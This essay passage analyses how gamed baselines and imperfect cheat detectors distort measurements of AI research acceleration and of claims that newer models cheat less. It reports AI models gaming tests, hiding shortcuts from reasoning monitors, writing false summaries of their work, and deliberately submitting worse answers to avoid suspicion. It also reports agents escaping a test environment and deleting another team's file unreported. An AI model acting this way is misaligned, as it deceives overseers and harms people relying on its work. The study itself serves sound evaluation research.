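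These figures show steady progress if we compare differences, which are 17.5 and 17.9, but slowing progress if we compare ratios. The second model's speed-up was 2.06 times the first's, while Mythos Preview's was 1.53 times the second's. Both ratios would have been 1.77 if the second model's speed-up had been 29.3× instead of 34×. An unnoticed shortcut that made the second model's code look 16% faster would therefore be enough to make steady progress look like a slowdown. This calculation is not evidence that the second model used such a shortcut.

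Anthropic did find cheating in its research tests of Mythos Preview, including two kinds it had not seen before, and excluded the runs in which they occurred. This keeps the known cheats out of the model's results. If the model tended to cheat in runs that were going badly, excluding those runs may also favour it slightly, for the same reason that discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts did.

A newly discovered cheat also raises doubts about older scores. Earlier models may never have used it, or they may have used it when nobody knew to look for it. A developer that removes the cheat from the new model's runs without searching the old ones judges the new model by a stricter standard. The old score then still includes its $G$ while the new one does not, which makes progress look too slow.

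Baselines can be wrong without any gaming. Anthropic reran an older model after finding a bug that affected its context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. This was a fault in the harness, the software that runs the test. It needs its own term in the formula:

$$S = C + G + E$$

where $E$ is the error from the harness and can be positive or negative. A model that sees less text than it should will usually score too low, which makes its successor's improvement look too big. An inflated predecessor does the opposite. If one old score suffers from both, they may partly cancel and leave a figure that looks perfectly reasonable.

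An older model's result can also serve as the target for timing a newer one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which people spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from one of two randomly assigned Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

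Suppose, for illustration, that some of the Opus 4.6 scripts had been fast because they skipped part of the training. The target would then be harder to reach than it should be. If honest work with Fable 5 took six hours to reach it, the speed-up would drop to 1.3, and if honest work never reached it, there would be no speed-up to report. People worked alongside the models in this study and had a chance to notice such a trick, but a test in which models work alone lacks that protection.

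Comparisons with a predecessor also inform safety decisions. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun task and information from Anthropic. The measured improvement depends on both models' results, so the older model's runs need to be checked as carefully as the newer one's.

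### Slope ratios

To find out whether progress is accelerating, researchers compare its speed in two periods. The slope is the gain in score per unit of time, and the slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means steady progress, and 2 means that progress has doubled in speed. With three models released at equal intervals,

$$R = \frac{S_3 - S_2}{S_2 - S_1}$$

Suppose the true scores are 100, 110 and 130. The gains are 10 and then 20, so $R = 2$. If gaming adds five points to the middle score, the gains become 15 and 15, and $R = 1$. The measured acceleration disappears even though the middle score is less than 5% too high. This small error has a large effect because the middle score is the end of one period and the start of the next, so the five extra points make the earlier slope too steep and the later one too shallow.

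Other patterns of gaming have different effects.

| Points added by gaming | Published scores | Gains | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 110, 130 | 10, 20 | 2 |
| 5 to the first model | 105, 110, 130 | 5, 20 | 4 |
| 5 to the middle model | 100, 115, 130 | 15, 15 | 1 |
| 5 to the last model | 100, 110, 135 | 10, 25 | 2.5 |
| 5 to every model | 105, 115, 135 | 10, 20 | 2 |
| 0, then 5, then 10 | 100, 115, 140 | 15, 25 | 1.67 |

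In the last row, gaming gets worse with every model, yet the measured acceleration is smaller than the true one because gaming grows at a steady rate, which dilutes the acceleration in capability. When both capability and gaming rise in both periods, the measured ratio always falls between capability's ratio and gaming's, so growing gaming exaggerates acceleration only if it accelerates more than capability does. Gaming can also make steady progress look like acceleration. If the true scores are 100, 110 and 120, but gaming adds five points to the last model's score, the measured ratio is 1.5 instead of 1.

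Researchers normally have more than three scores, which helps. Suppose five models have true scores of 100, 110, 120, 140 and 160, and one line is fitted to the first three and another to the last three. The second line's slope is 2 times the first's. If gaming adds five points to the third model's score, which is used in both fits, that ratio falls to 1.4. This error is large, but smaller than the one with three models.

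An inflated score can also remove a later model from the data altogether if the analysis counts only models that beat every earlier release. This approach is common, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has used it by default. If a model with a true score of 110 is reported at 115, a successor with an accurate score of 113 a few months later isn't a record and never appears on the chart. For its study of whether AI progress has accelerated, Epoch AI also tried a list of the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would include such a successor, and two versions based on the best score available each day. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of the four selections and reports that its broad conclusions held for all of them.

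Anthropic's slope ratios for Mythos Preview depend heavily on where the second period starts. Anthropic measured the slopes on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so on a line drawn between the two, each point of inflation in the older model's score lowers the slope by about six points a year. Anthropic concluded that the new model's gains were above the earlier trend but that AI-accelerated research was not the cause, and added that it was less confident of this than for any previous model.

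### Is Anthropic improving its models faster?

The best-known estimate of this kind appeared in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers, who spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can examine only part of the case.

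The main public evidence compares rates of improvement before and after October 2025, again on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index has no natural unit, so the data can't show whether ten points near the top represent the same progress as ten points lower down. Fithian makes much the same objection to counting doublings.

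The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

An understated score has the opposite effect of a gamed one. In the three-model example, lowering the middle score by five points makes the gains 5 and 25, and their ratio 5. If Anthropic's models from just before October 2025 scored lower than they should have, the 1.9 is too high. On METR's second reading, the 1.4 may be the less reliable figure, because competitors' scores would partly reflect how well their developers had prepared them for the tests. Such tuning enters the formula in the same place as $G$, but it needn't involve cheating during a test, and METR doesn't say that it did in either reading.

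We can still estimate how much gaming it would take to change the result. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the later trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, and dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 for the earlier trend. The estimates here treat each period as a straight line from its first score to its last. If gaming had inflated only the newest models' scores, by two points, the true ratio of the later trend to the earlier one would be about 1.8. If it had instead inflated only the scores of models from around October 2025 by the same amount, the true ratio would be about 2.2. To account for all of the acceleration, gaming would have to inflate the newest models' scores by about 14 points more than those of models from a year earlier, which is nearly half of the year's measured gain. Someone would probably notice gaming on that scale across a mixture of benchmarks, but a smaller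 error in either direction could easily go unnoticed.

The estimate also depends on which models are included in the fit. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including newer internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. dprkay redrew the graph with several selections of models and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well.

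The change could also have causes unrelated to faulty scores. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained with large amounts of RL to reason before answering. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company's scores sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning later than OpenAI did. Brinsa adds that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look bigger than it is. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance played a large part in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI.

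The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. It applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. With estimates this close to 2, an error of a point or two in an old model's score could change whether the company appears to have crossed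 the threshold.

Errors in the ratio also grow when people draw further conclusions from it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers' own work if overall progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve at more than twice the old rate, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Better methods require both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of about 4 to 9 times.

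The same calculation works with METR's two ratios, 1.9 and 1.4. If better methods accounted for half of progress before the change, a slope ratio of $R$ requires methods to improve $1 + 2(R-1)$ times as fast as before, and labour to speed up by the square of that factor. A ratio of 1.9 then implies that AI makes researchers 7.8 times as fast, and a ratio of 1.4 implies 3.2 times.

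## Claims that a new model cheats less than the last

Developers often report that a new model behaves better than the one before. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by essentially all available measures". When the claim is about cheating, the baseline is the older model's cheating rate, which includes only the cheats that somebody noticed.

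If a model cheats in a fraction $t$ of its attempts, and the developer's detector has recall $r$ (the share of real cheats that it flags), the observed cheating rate is

$$O = t\,r$$

Suppose M1 cheats on 10% of its tasks and the detector catches 90% of those cheats, so the company observes a rate of 9%. M2 cheats on 12% of its tasks, but in ways that the detector catches only half the time, so the company observes 6%. It reports that cheating has fallen by a third, when it has risen by a fifth. Undetected cheats, which are the ones that could end up in the training data for the next model, have risen from 1% of tasks to 6%.

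The true rate has fallen only if recall has held up well enough:

$$\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \frac{O_2}{O_1}$$

In the example, recall on M2 would have to be above 0.9 × 6/9, or 60%. The company can calculate this threshold without knowing the recall on M2, and then consider whether its detector is likely to be that good.

False alarms complicate the comparison a little. If the detector also flags a fraction $f$ of honest attempts, the observed rate becomes $tr + (1-t)f$. With $f$ at 2%, M1's observed rate would be 10.8% instead of 9%. A company that fixed the false alarms before testing M2 would see a 1.8-point drop even if M2 behaved like M1.

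### The Gemini training run

Many detectors rely on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because models often write there that they are about to take a shortcut. Such a detector catches a smaller share of shortcuts if a model keeps taking them but stops writing about them. Google found that this happened in one of its training runs.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it in its reasoning. The model loses less reward by not mentioning it, because the shortcut is still rewarded.

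Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of the model's reward hacks that were silent, meaning that it took the shortcut without mentioning it, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

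The 61% is a fall in how often certain terms appeared, so it does not mean the model admitted to 61% fewer shortcuts. For a rough estimate of what a detector would have reported, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that this number grew in line with the suspicious features, to 126. The model would have mentioned about 89 shortcuts at the start and 80 at the end. A detector that caught every shortcut the model mentioned, and no others, would have reported a 10% fall while the real number rose by 26%. The number of shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen about fourfold, from 11 to 46.

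The suspicious features are only a proxy for cheating, so the 26% could be somewhat off. But Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever set the penalty. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

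A detector that relies on a model's reasoning can also miss cheats that nobody has trained the model to hide. *Why do models task game*, a research post that mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, looked at cases where models misreported their own work. Their reasoning often contained no plan to deceive, only something like "Let me summarize what I've done", followed by a false summary. It is unclear whether the models meant to deceive anyone, but either way the reasoning contains nothing incriminating for the detector to find.

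Reusing M1's transcripts might lower recall too. If the company discards every transcript in which M1 mentions a shortcut and trains M2 on the rest, the only cheats left for M2 to imitate are ones M1 didn't mention. M2 could cheat less than M1 and still be harder to catch. This is conjecture, because Google's experiment did not involve an older model's transcripts.

### What the model expects the grader to reward

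Even if a test caught every instance of cheating, it would not settle whether a new model cheats less than the last, because a model may behave well in a test only because it expects good behaviour to be rewarded there. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on a way to measure this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, in training or in a test.

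Reward-seeking is different from gaming. A model can learn to skip difficult tests without representing a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it expects the grader to reward good behavior.

The researchers changed a model's beliefs to see how it would then behave. They wrote synthetic documents, in the style of academic papers, news articles and textbooks, that presented invented facts as true. In one set, a grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while another authority, such as the model's users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. A second set reversed the two preferences. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks.

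*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, defines the result as

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $f$ is the feature, here list comprehensions, and $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model uses it rather than the alternative. In the first term the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers the opposite. In the second term their preferences are swapped. If one copy used list comprehensions 90% of the time and the other 20%, the gap would be 70 points in the grader's favour.

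The researchers included the opposing authority to rule out simpler explanations. A model that had read only that graders like list comprehensions might use them because it concluded that users like them too, or because it already had them in mind. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been much easier, but the researchers avoided this because models can recognise such a prompt as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward that.

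The method gave sensible results on models with known habits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat, and its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

Højmark and colleagues then tested checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in an RL run that contained no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The documents now described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

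| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |

Which checkpoint broke its promise less often depended on what the model believed was rewarded. The later checkpoint broke its promise less than half as often as the earlier one when the model believed that honesty was rewarded, but more than twice as often when it believed that finishing was rewarded. A developer whose test resembled the first condition would report an improvement, even if it counted every broken promise correctly.

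The difference between rows is more reliable than the individual percentages. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting level, probably because both contained so much about honesty. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, which is plenty to distinguish a gap of 78 points from one of 16. A second test, in which the model suffered consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. But these are checkpoints of a single model before safety training, so they do not show how the released o3 or its successors behave.

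A replication attempt in December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), did not find the effect reported in o3. It used Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL. It was a training course project, and vigji released the code, the documents and all the outputs so others can check it. Olmo may have had too little RL, or be too weak a model, to learn much about its graders. The o3 result could also be peculiar to o3. We can't tell which from one failed replication on a very different model, but it does count against the idea that RL always makes models reward-seeking.

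*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) found that Olmo 3.1 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation about twice as often as Olmo 3 did. The only difference between the two 32-billion-parameter versions was roughly three more weeks of RL for Olmo 3.1. Earlier work by the research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute had found that such awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are.

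More training does not always increase gaming. Bharadwaj and Kirk found almost none during pretraining and a substantial rise during SFT. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then made it fall sharply, before it rose substantially again during RL. A safety comparison between two models could therefore depend on which stage of training each one finished with.

### Tests on which the newest models do well

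Some recent results are hard to attribute to worse detection. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave in safety tests. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and the tracker lists results for 20 models. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

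| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The table leaves out most of the models. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

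Lower recall is a poor explanation for the largest differences. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, the test would have to miss almost 99% of Astra's cheats, even if it caught all of the Gemini model's. Lower recall could explain a smaller gap, such as the one between 4.1% and 8.0%, if the test caught the Claude models' cheats half as often.

In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The missing file is evidence of the deletion, whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning. The example also shows that Gray Swan counts some conduct that is closer to recklessness than to gaming a score. The company keeps its test items private, so models are unlikely to have trained on them, but a developer could still train on similar tasks.

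Most of these comparisons are between rival models rather than between a model and its predecessor. The two Google models come closest, and the newer one's rate is about eight times lower, though they may not be versions of the same product. OpenAI's results also suggest a real improvement. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol held METR's record for detected cheating among public models, and about five months later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's test. Those were different tests, so results for both models on the same scenarios would be much better evidence.

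Anthropic's system cards also show that its models have become less likely to cheat on impossible coding tasks, which have no honest solution. These tasks solve much of the recall problem, because any model that passes the tests must have cheated. The developer can therefore count successful cheats without reading the reasoning or knowing which trick the model used. But this count misses failed attempts, and a model may recognise an impossible task as a test. The rates also don't carry over directly to ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution.

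A lower cheating rate doesn't necessarily mean less risk, because a rate counts a harmless trick and a serious breach equally. Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for its previous models, even though Mythos Preview was better aligned than they were. It acted badly less often, but it was more capable when it did. InternetUA describes a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A cheating rate would count that break-in and an overwritten test file as one incident each.

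### Telling fewer cheats from fewer detections

A company that claims an improvement should measure recall separately for each model, because a detector tuned on M1's cheats may not recognise M2's. Without those measurements, it is hard to dismiss METR's view that fewer visible faults could be a worrying sign. The company should also run its current detector on both models, because better detection can hide a real improvement. If the true cheating rate falls from 12% to 8% while recall rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the observed rate rises from 6% to 7.2%, and the new model appears to cheat more.

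Another way to check such a claim is to compare the models' scores with a shortcut available and with it closed off. Suppose M1 passes 60% of a set of tasks when it can edit the tests and 50% when it can't, while M2 passes 70% and 58%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 12. If the cheating rate reported by the detector fell from 9% to 6% over the same period, the company would know the detector was missing more. This method doesn't require anyone to recognise cheating, but it works only for shortcuts the company knows how to close. It also understates cheating on tasks the model could have solved honestly.

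Comparing a detector that reads only the model's reasoning with one that reads only its solutions can also help. In the Gemini run, the words in the reasoning pointed to less cheating and the solutions pointed to more. If both detectors show a fall, the model is less likely to have merely stopped mentioning its shortcuts. Either detector can still miss cheating by a model that disguises its results. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Its reasoning revealed this, but a model that left it out of its reasoning might have escaped both detectors.

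The developer can also vary what the model believes about the grader, as in the o3 experiment. If M2 cheats less than M1 whether or not it expects cheating to be punished, it has probably improved. If it cheats less only when it expects punishment, it may have learned more about the grader without becoming less willing to cheat.

It may also help to check related habits that the developer never trained against. *Why do models task game* reports that across many models, those that cheat more as agents also tend to make up plausible answers more often when asked impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. If cheating has really declined, made-up answers might decline too. But the link is only a correlation, and both habits could reflect a developer's priorities. If measured cheating fell and made-up answers didn't, that would be a reason to look more closely,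 not proof of hidden cheating.

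## Whether the distortion grows from one generation to the next

The company will probably use M2's transcripts, labels and scores to build M3, so any cheating that M2 inherited from M1 could be passed on again. Whether the cheating grows or fades from one model to the next depends on how strongly training amplifies the cheats in the data, how many of them the company removes, and how many honest solutions dilute the rest.

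### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose a share $c$ of the training data consists of cheats, and a model trained on it cheats in a fraction $Ac$ of its attempts, where $A$ is an amplification factor. The model solves a fraction $s$ of its tasks honestly. The company keeps the passing transcripts, and a filter removes a share $r$ of the cheats among them. The contamination share for the next model is then

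$$c_{\text{next}} = \frac{(1-r)\,A\,c}{(1-r)\,A\,c + s}$$

When $c$ is small, the denominator is close to $s$, so each generation multiplies the contamination by about

$$k = \frac{A(1-r)}{s}$$

Contamination grows if $k$ is above 1 and fades if it is below.

If $A = 5$, $s = 0.8$ and the starting contamination share is 1%, the first model trained on the data cheats in 5% of its attempts. If the filter removes 90% of the cheats, the share falls to 0.62% in the next generation and 0.39% in the one after. If the filter removes 70%, the share rises to 1.8% and then 3.3%. The share grows when the filter removes less than $r = 1 - s/A$ of the cheats, which is 84% here. On harder tasks, where the model solves only 20% honestly ($s = 0.2$), the filter would have to catch 96% of cheats to keep the share from growing.

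The formula works only while cheating is fairly rare. With the weaker filter, by the fourth generation the model would cheat in 29% of its attempts and solve another 80% honestly, which is impossible because the total exceeds 100%. Real cheating would have to level off before then.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that $r$ stays the same from one generation to the next. Suppose 90% of the original cheats are blatant and the filter catches all of them, while the other 10% are subtle and it catches none. In the first generation, the contamination share falls to 0.62% as before, but all the remaining cheats are subtle. If the next model copies the tricks it has seen, as some of Khalifa and colleagues' student models seemed to do, the filter catches none of its cheats and the share rises to 3.7%. A company that had measured its filter only on M1 would have expected the share to fall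 to 0.39% and the problem to disappear.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Researchers studying model collapse have faced a similar question. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before, and found that quality got steadily worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that this depended on discarding the old data. In linear regression, which is simple enough to solve exactly, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the last, but it stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many generations follow, if developers add the new data to the old.

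The same choice affects cheating. The table continues the example with $A = 5$ and $s = 0.8$, on the assumption that every generation produces as much new data as the original set contained.

| Contamination of the training set | 90% filter, data replaced | 90% filter, data added | 70% filter, data replaced | 70% filter, data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
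| After one generation | 0.62% | 0.81% | 1.84% | 1.42% |
| After two | 0.39% | 0.71% | 3.34% | 1.81% |
| After three | 0.24% | 0.64% | 5.89% | 2.18% |

Adding new data to the old set, instead of replacing it, slows the growth of contamination when the filter is weak. It also slows the recovery when the filter is good, because the old cheats stay in the set. The threshold remains $k = 1$, above which contamination still rises.

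So keeping old data helps less here than it does against model collapse. In a collapse experiment, the original human text is sound, and keeping it stops later models from drifting. Here the old data includes M1's transcripts, which contain cheats. Adding data with no cheats would move the dividing line. If such data made up half of every training set, it would halve $k$, lowering the 70% filter's value from 1.875 to 0.94, just low enough for the contamination to shrink.

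### How strongly training amplifies a habit

Nobody has measured $A$ in a production pipeline, and the experiments give very different values. In the Countdown experiment, one model trained on data containing 1.2% cheats gamed over 96% of puzzles, which makes $A$ about 80, while another model trained on the same data hardly gamed at all. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the open research group EleutherAI, also found a large difference between models. The group fine-tuned two models on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new types. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them, so they were about equally able to cheat. Without that instruction, gpt-oss-20b still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, and Qwen3-32B in fewer than 5%.

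RL can also produce cheating in a model that inherited none. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B could earn rewards either by solving programming problems or by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Nobody had shown it this trick or suggested it. In every run the researchers observed, it started cheating within about 80 to 100 training steps, and it ended up cheating 79% of the time.

A model may cheat even after training on clean data. If it does so at a rate $b$, its total cheating rate becomes $b + Ac$. With the 90% filter and $b = 1\%$, contamination settles at about 0.33% instead of fading to zero, and the cheating rate settles at about 2.7%. Inheritance then more than doubles the cheating rate without causing runaway growth, and a company that saw a steady 2.7% in successive models might easily attribute all of it to RL. In an environment as easy to exploit as the one Qwen3-4B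 trained in, though, $b$ is so large that inherited examples make little difference.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and released on 3 December 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during RL, and how strongly. The researchers argue that the debate over such changes is still mostly qualitative, and that measurements would give people with rival explanations something to test. They have checked the framework on several RL pipelines and models.

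A much older formula gives the general idea of measuring selection. George Price published an equation in 1970 that describes how natural selection changes a trait. For a trait that an attempt either has or lacks, it becomes

$$p_{\text{next}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(w_1 - w_0)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts with the trait, $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the average rewards with and without it, and $\bar{w}$ is the average reward overall. This is exact if training makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, which RL does only roughly.

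Suppose a model cheats in 2% of its attempts, and cheating attempts earn an average reward of $w_1 = 0.6$ while honest attempts earn $w_0 = 0.5$. One round of selection raises the cheating rate from 2% to 2.4%, which would be easy to miss. After 20 rounds with the same rewards, the rate is 44%. If honest attempts earned as much as cheating ones, $w_1 - w_0$ would be zero and cheating would not spread. Hard tasks are risky partly because honest attempts at them mostly earn nothing.

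The factor $p(1-p)$ is tiny when a habit is rare, so how often a model cheats before RL starts strongly affects how soon RL makes cheating common. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the AI safety group Geodesic, illustrates a similar effect, which the group calls "rich-get-richer dynamics". An older model's transcripts can do damage out of proportion to their number, because SFT on them sets how common cheating is when RL starts.

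$A$ may also change as training methods change. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when RL favours reasoning about reward over behaviours that earn reward without it. In that model, reasoning about reward can start out rarer and still come to dominate if the training is more diverse. Presumably this is because a specific trick earns reward in only a few environments, while working out what the grader rewards helps in most of them. If real training works this way, a company that keeps adding new kinds of task could see $A$ rise over the generations even with equally clean data. So far, though, the result has been derived only in the toy model.

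### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case of a habit passing through several production models is the tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins. This verbal tic had nothing to do with cheating, but it earned reward, spread, and turned up in the training data of a later model.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look especially alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses.

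OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. It compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problems that didn't, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the answers with those words tended to get a higher reward. In terms of the Price equation, $w_1$ was higher than $w_0$.

The tic then spread to responses generated without the Nerdy instructions, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model had them. As mentions of the creatures rose with the instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same tic, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

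OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to limit the mentions.

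The published figures are not enough to tell whether this is an instance of the recurrence model with $k$ above 1. OpenAI does not report what share of the SFT data contained the tic, or how a model trained without those examples behaved. The faulty reward was also still in use for part of this period, so some of the growth from one model to the next may have come from the reward acting again each time rather than from old transcripts. GPT-5.5 can't be used to separate the two causes, because its training started before the fix and could have involved both.

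For cheating, the timing of discovery matters more than the size of the increase. A filter can't remove a habit that nobody has noticed, so $r$ may have been close to zero for a model already in training when the problem was discovered. With $A = 5$ and $s = 0.8$, one unfiltered generation would raise the contamination share from 0.1% to 0.62%. Four generations with a 90% filter would then be needed to bring it back below 0.1%.

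Goblins were also unusually easy to detect. Users complained about them, employees joked about them, and OpenAI could find them by searching for a word. Even so, about five months passed between the first check and the published explanation. Users are less likely to notice an overwritten test, and searching for a single word won't find it.

### Tasks written by models that cheat

In September 2026, the AI researcher Will Brown suggested another way cheating could build up. Models that cheat a little would write and check the tasks used to train the next models. If they wrote or approved tasks with loopholes, the next models would get more practice at cheating, then write tasks for their successors. This could happen even if no transcripts of cheating entered the training data.

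A second invented example shows why it matters that the same model both writes and checks. Suppose 20% of new tasks have a loophole and the checker misses half of those, so 10% of the tasks used in training can be gamed. Suppose also that training on such tasks makes a model worse at both jobs. For every percentage point of gameable tasks, both the share of new tasks with a loophole and the share of loopholes the checker misses rise by half a point. If $h$ is the share of gameable tasks, then

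$$h_{\text{next}} = (0.2 + 0.5h)(0.5 + 0.5h)$$

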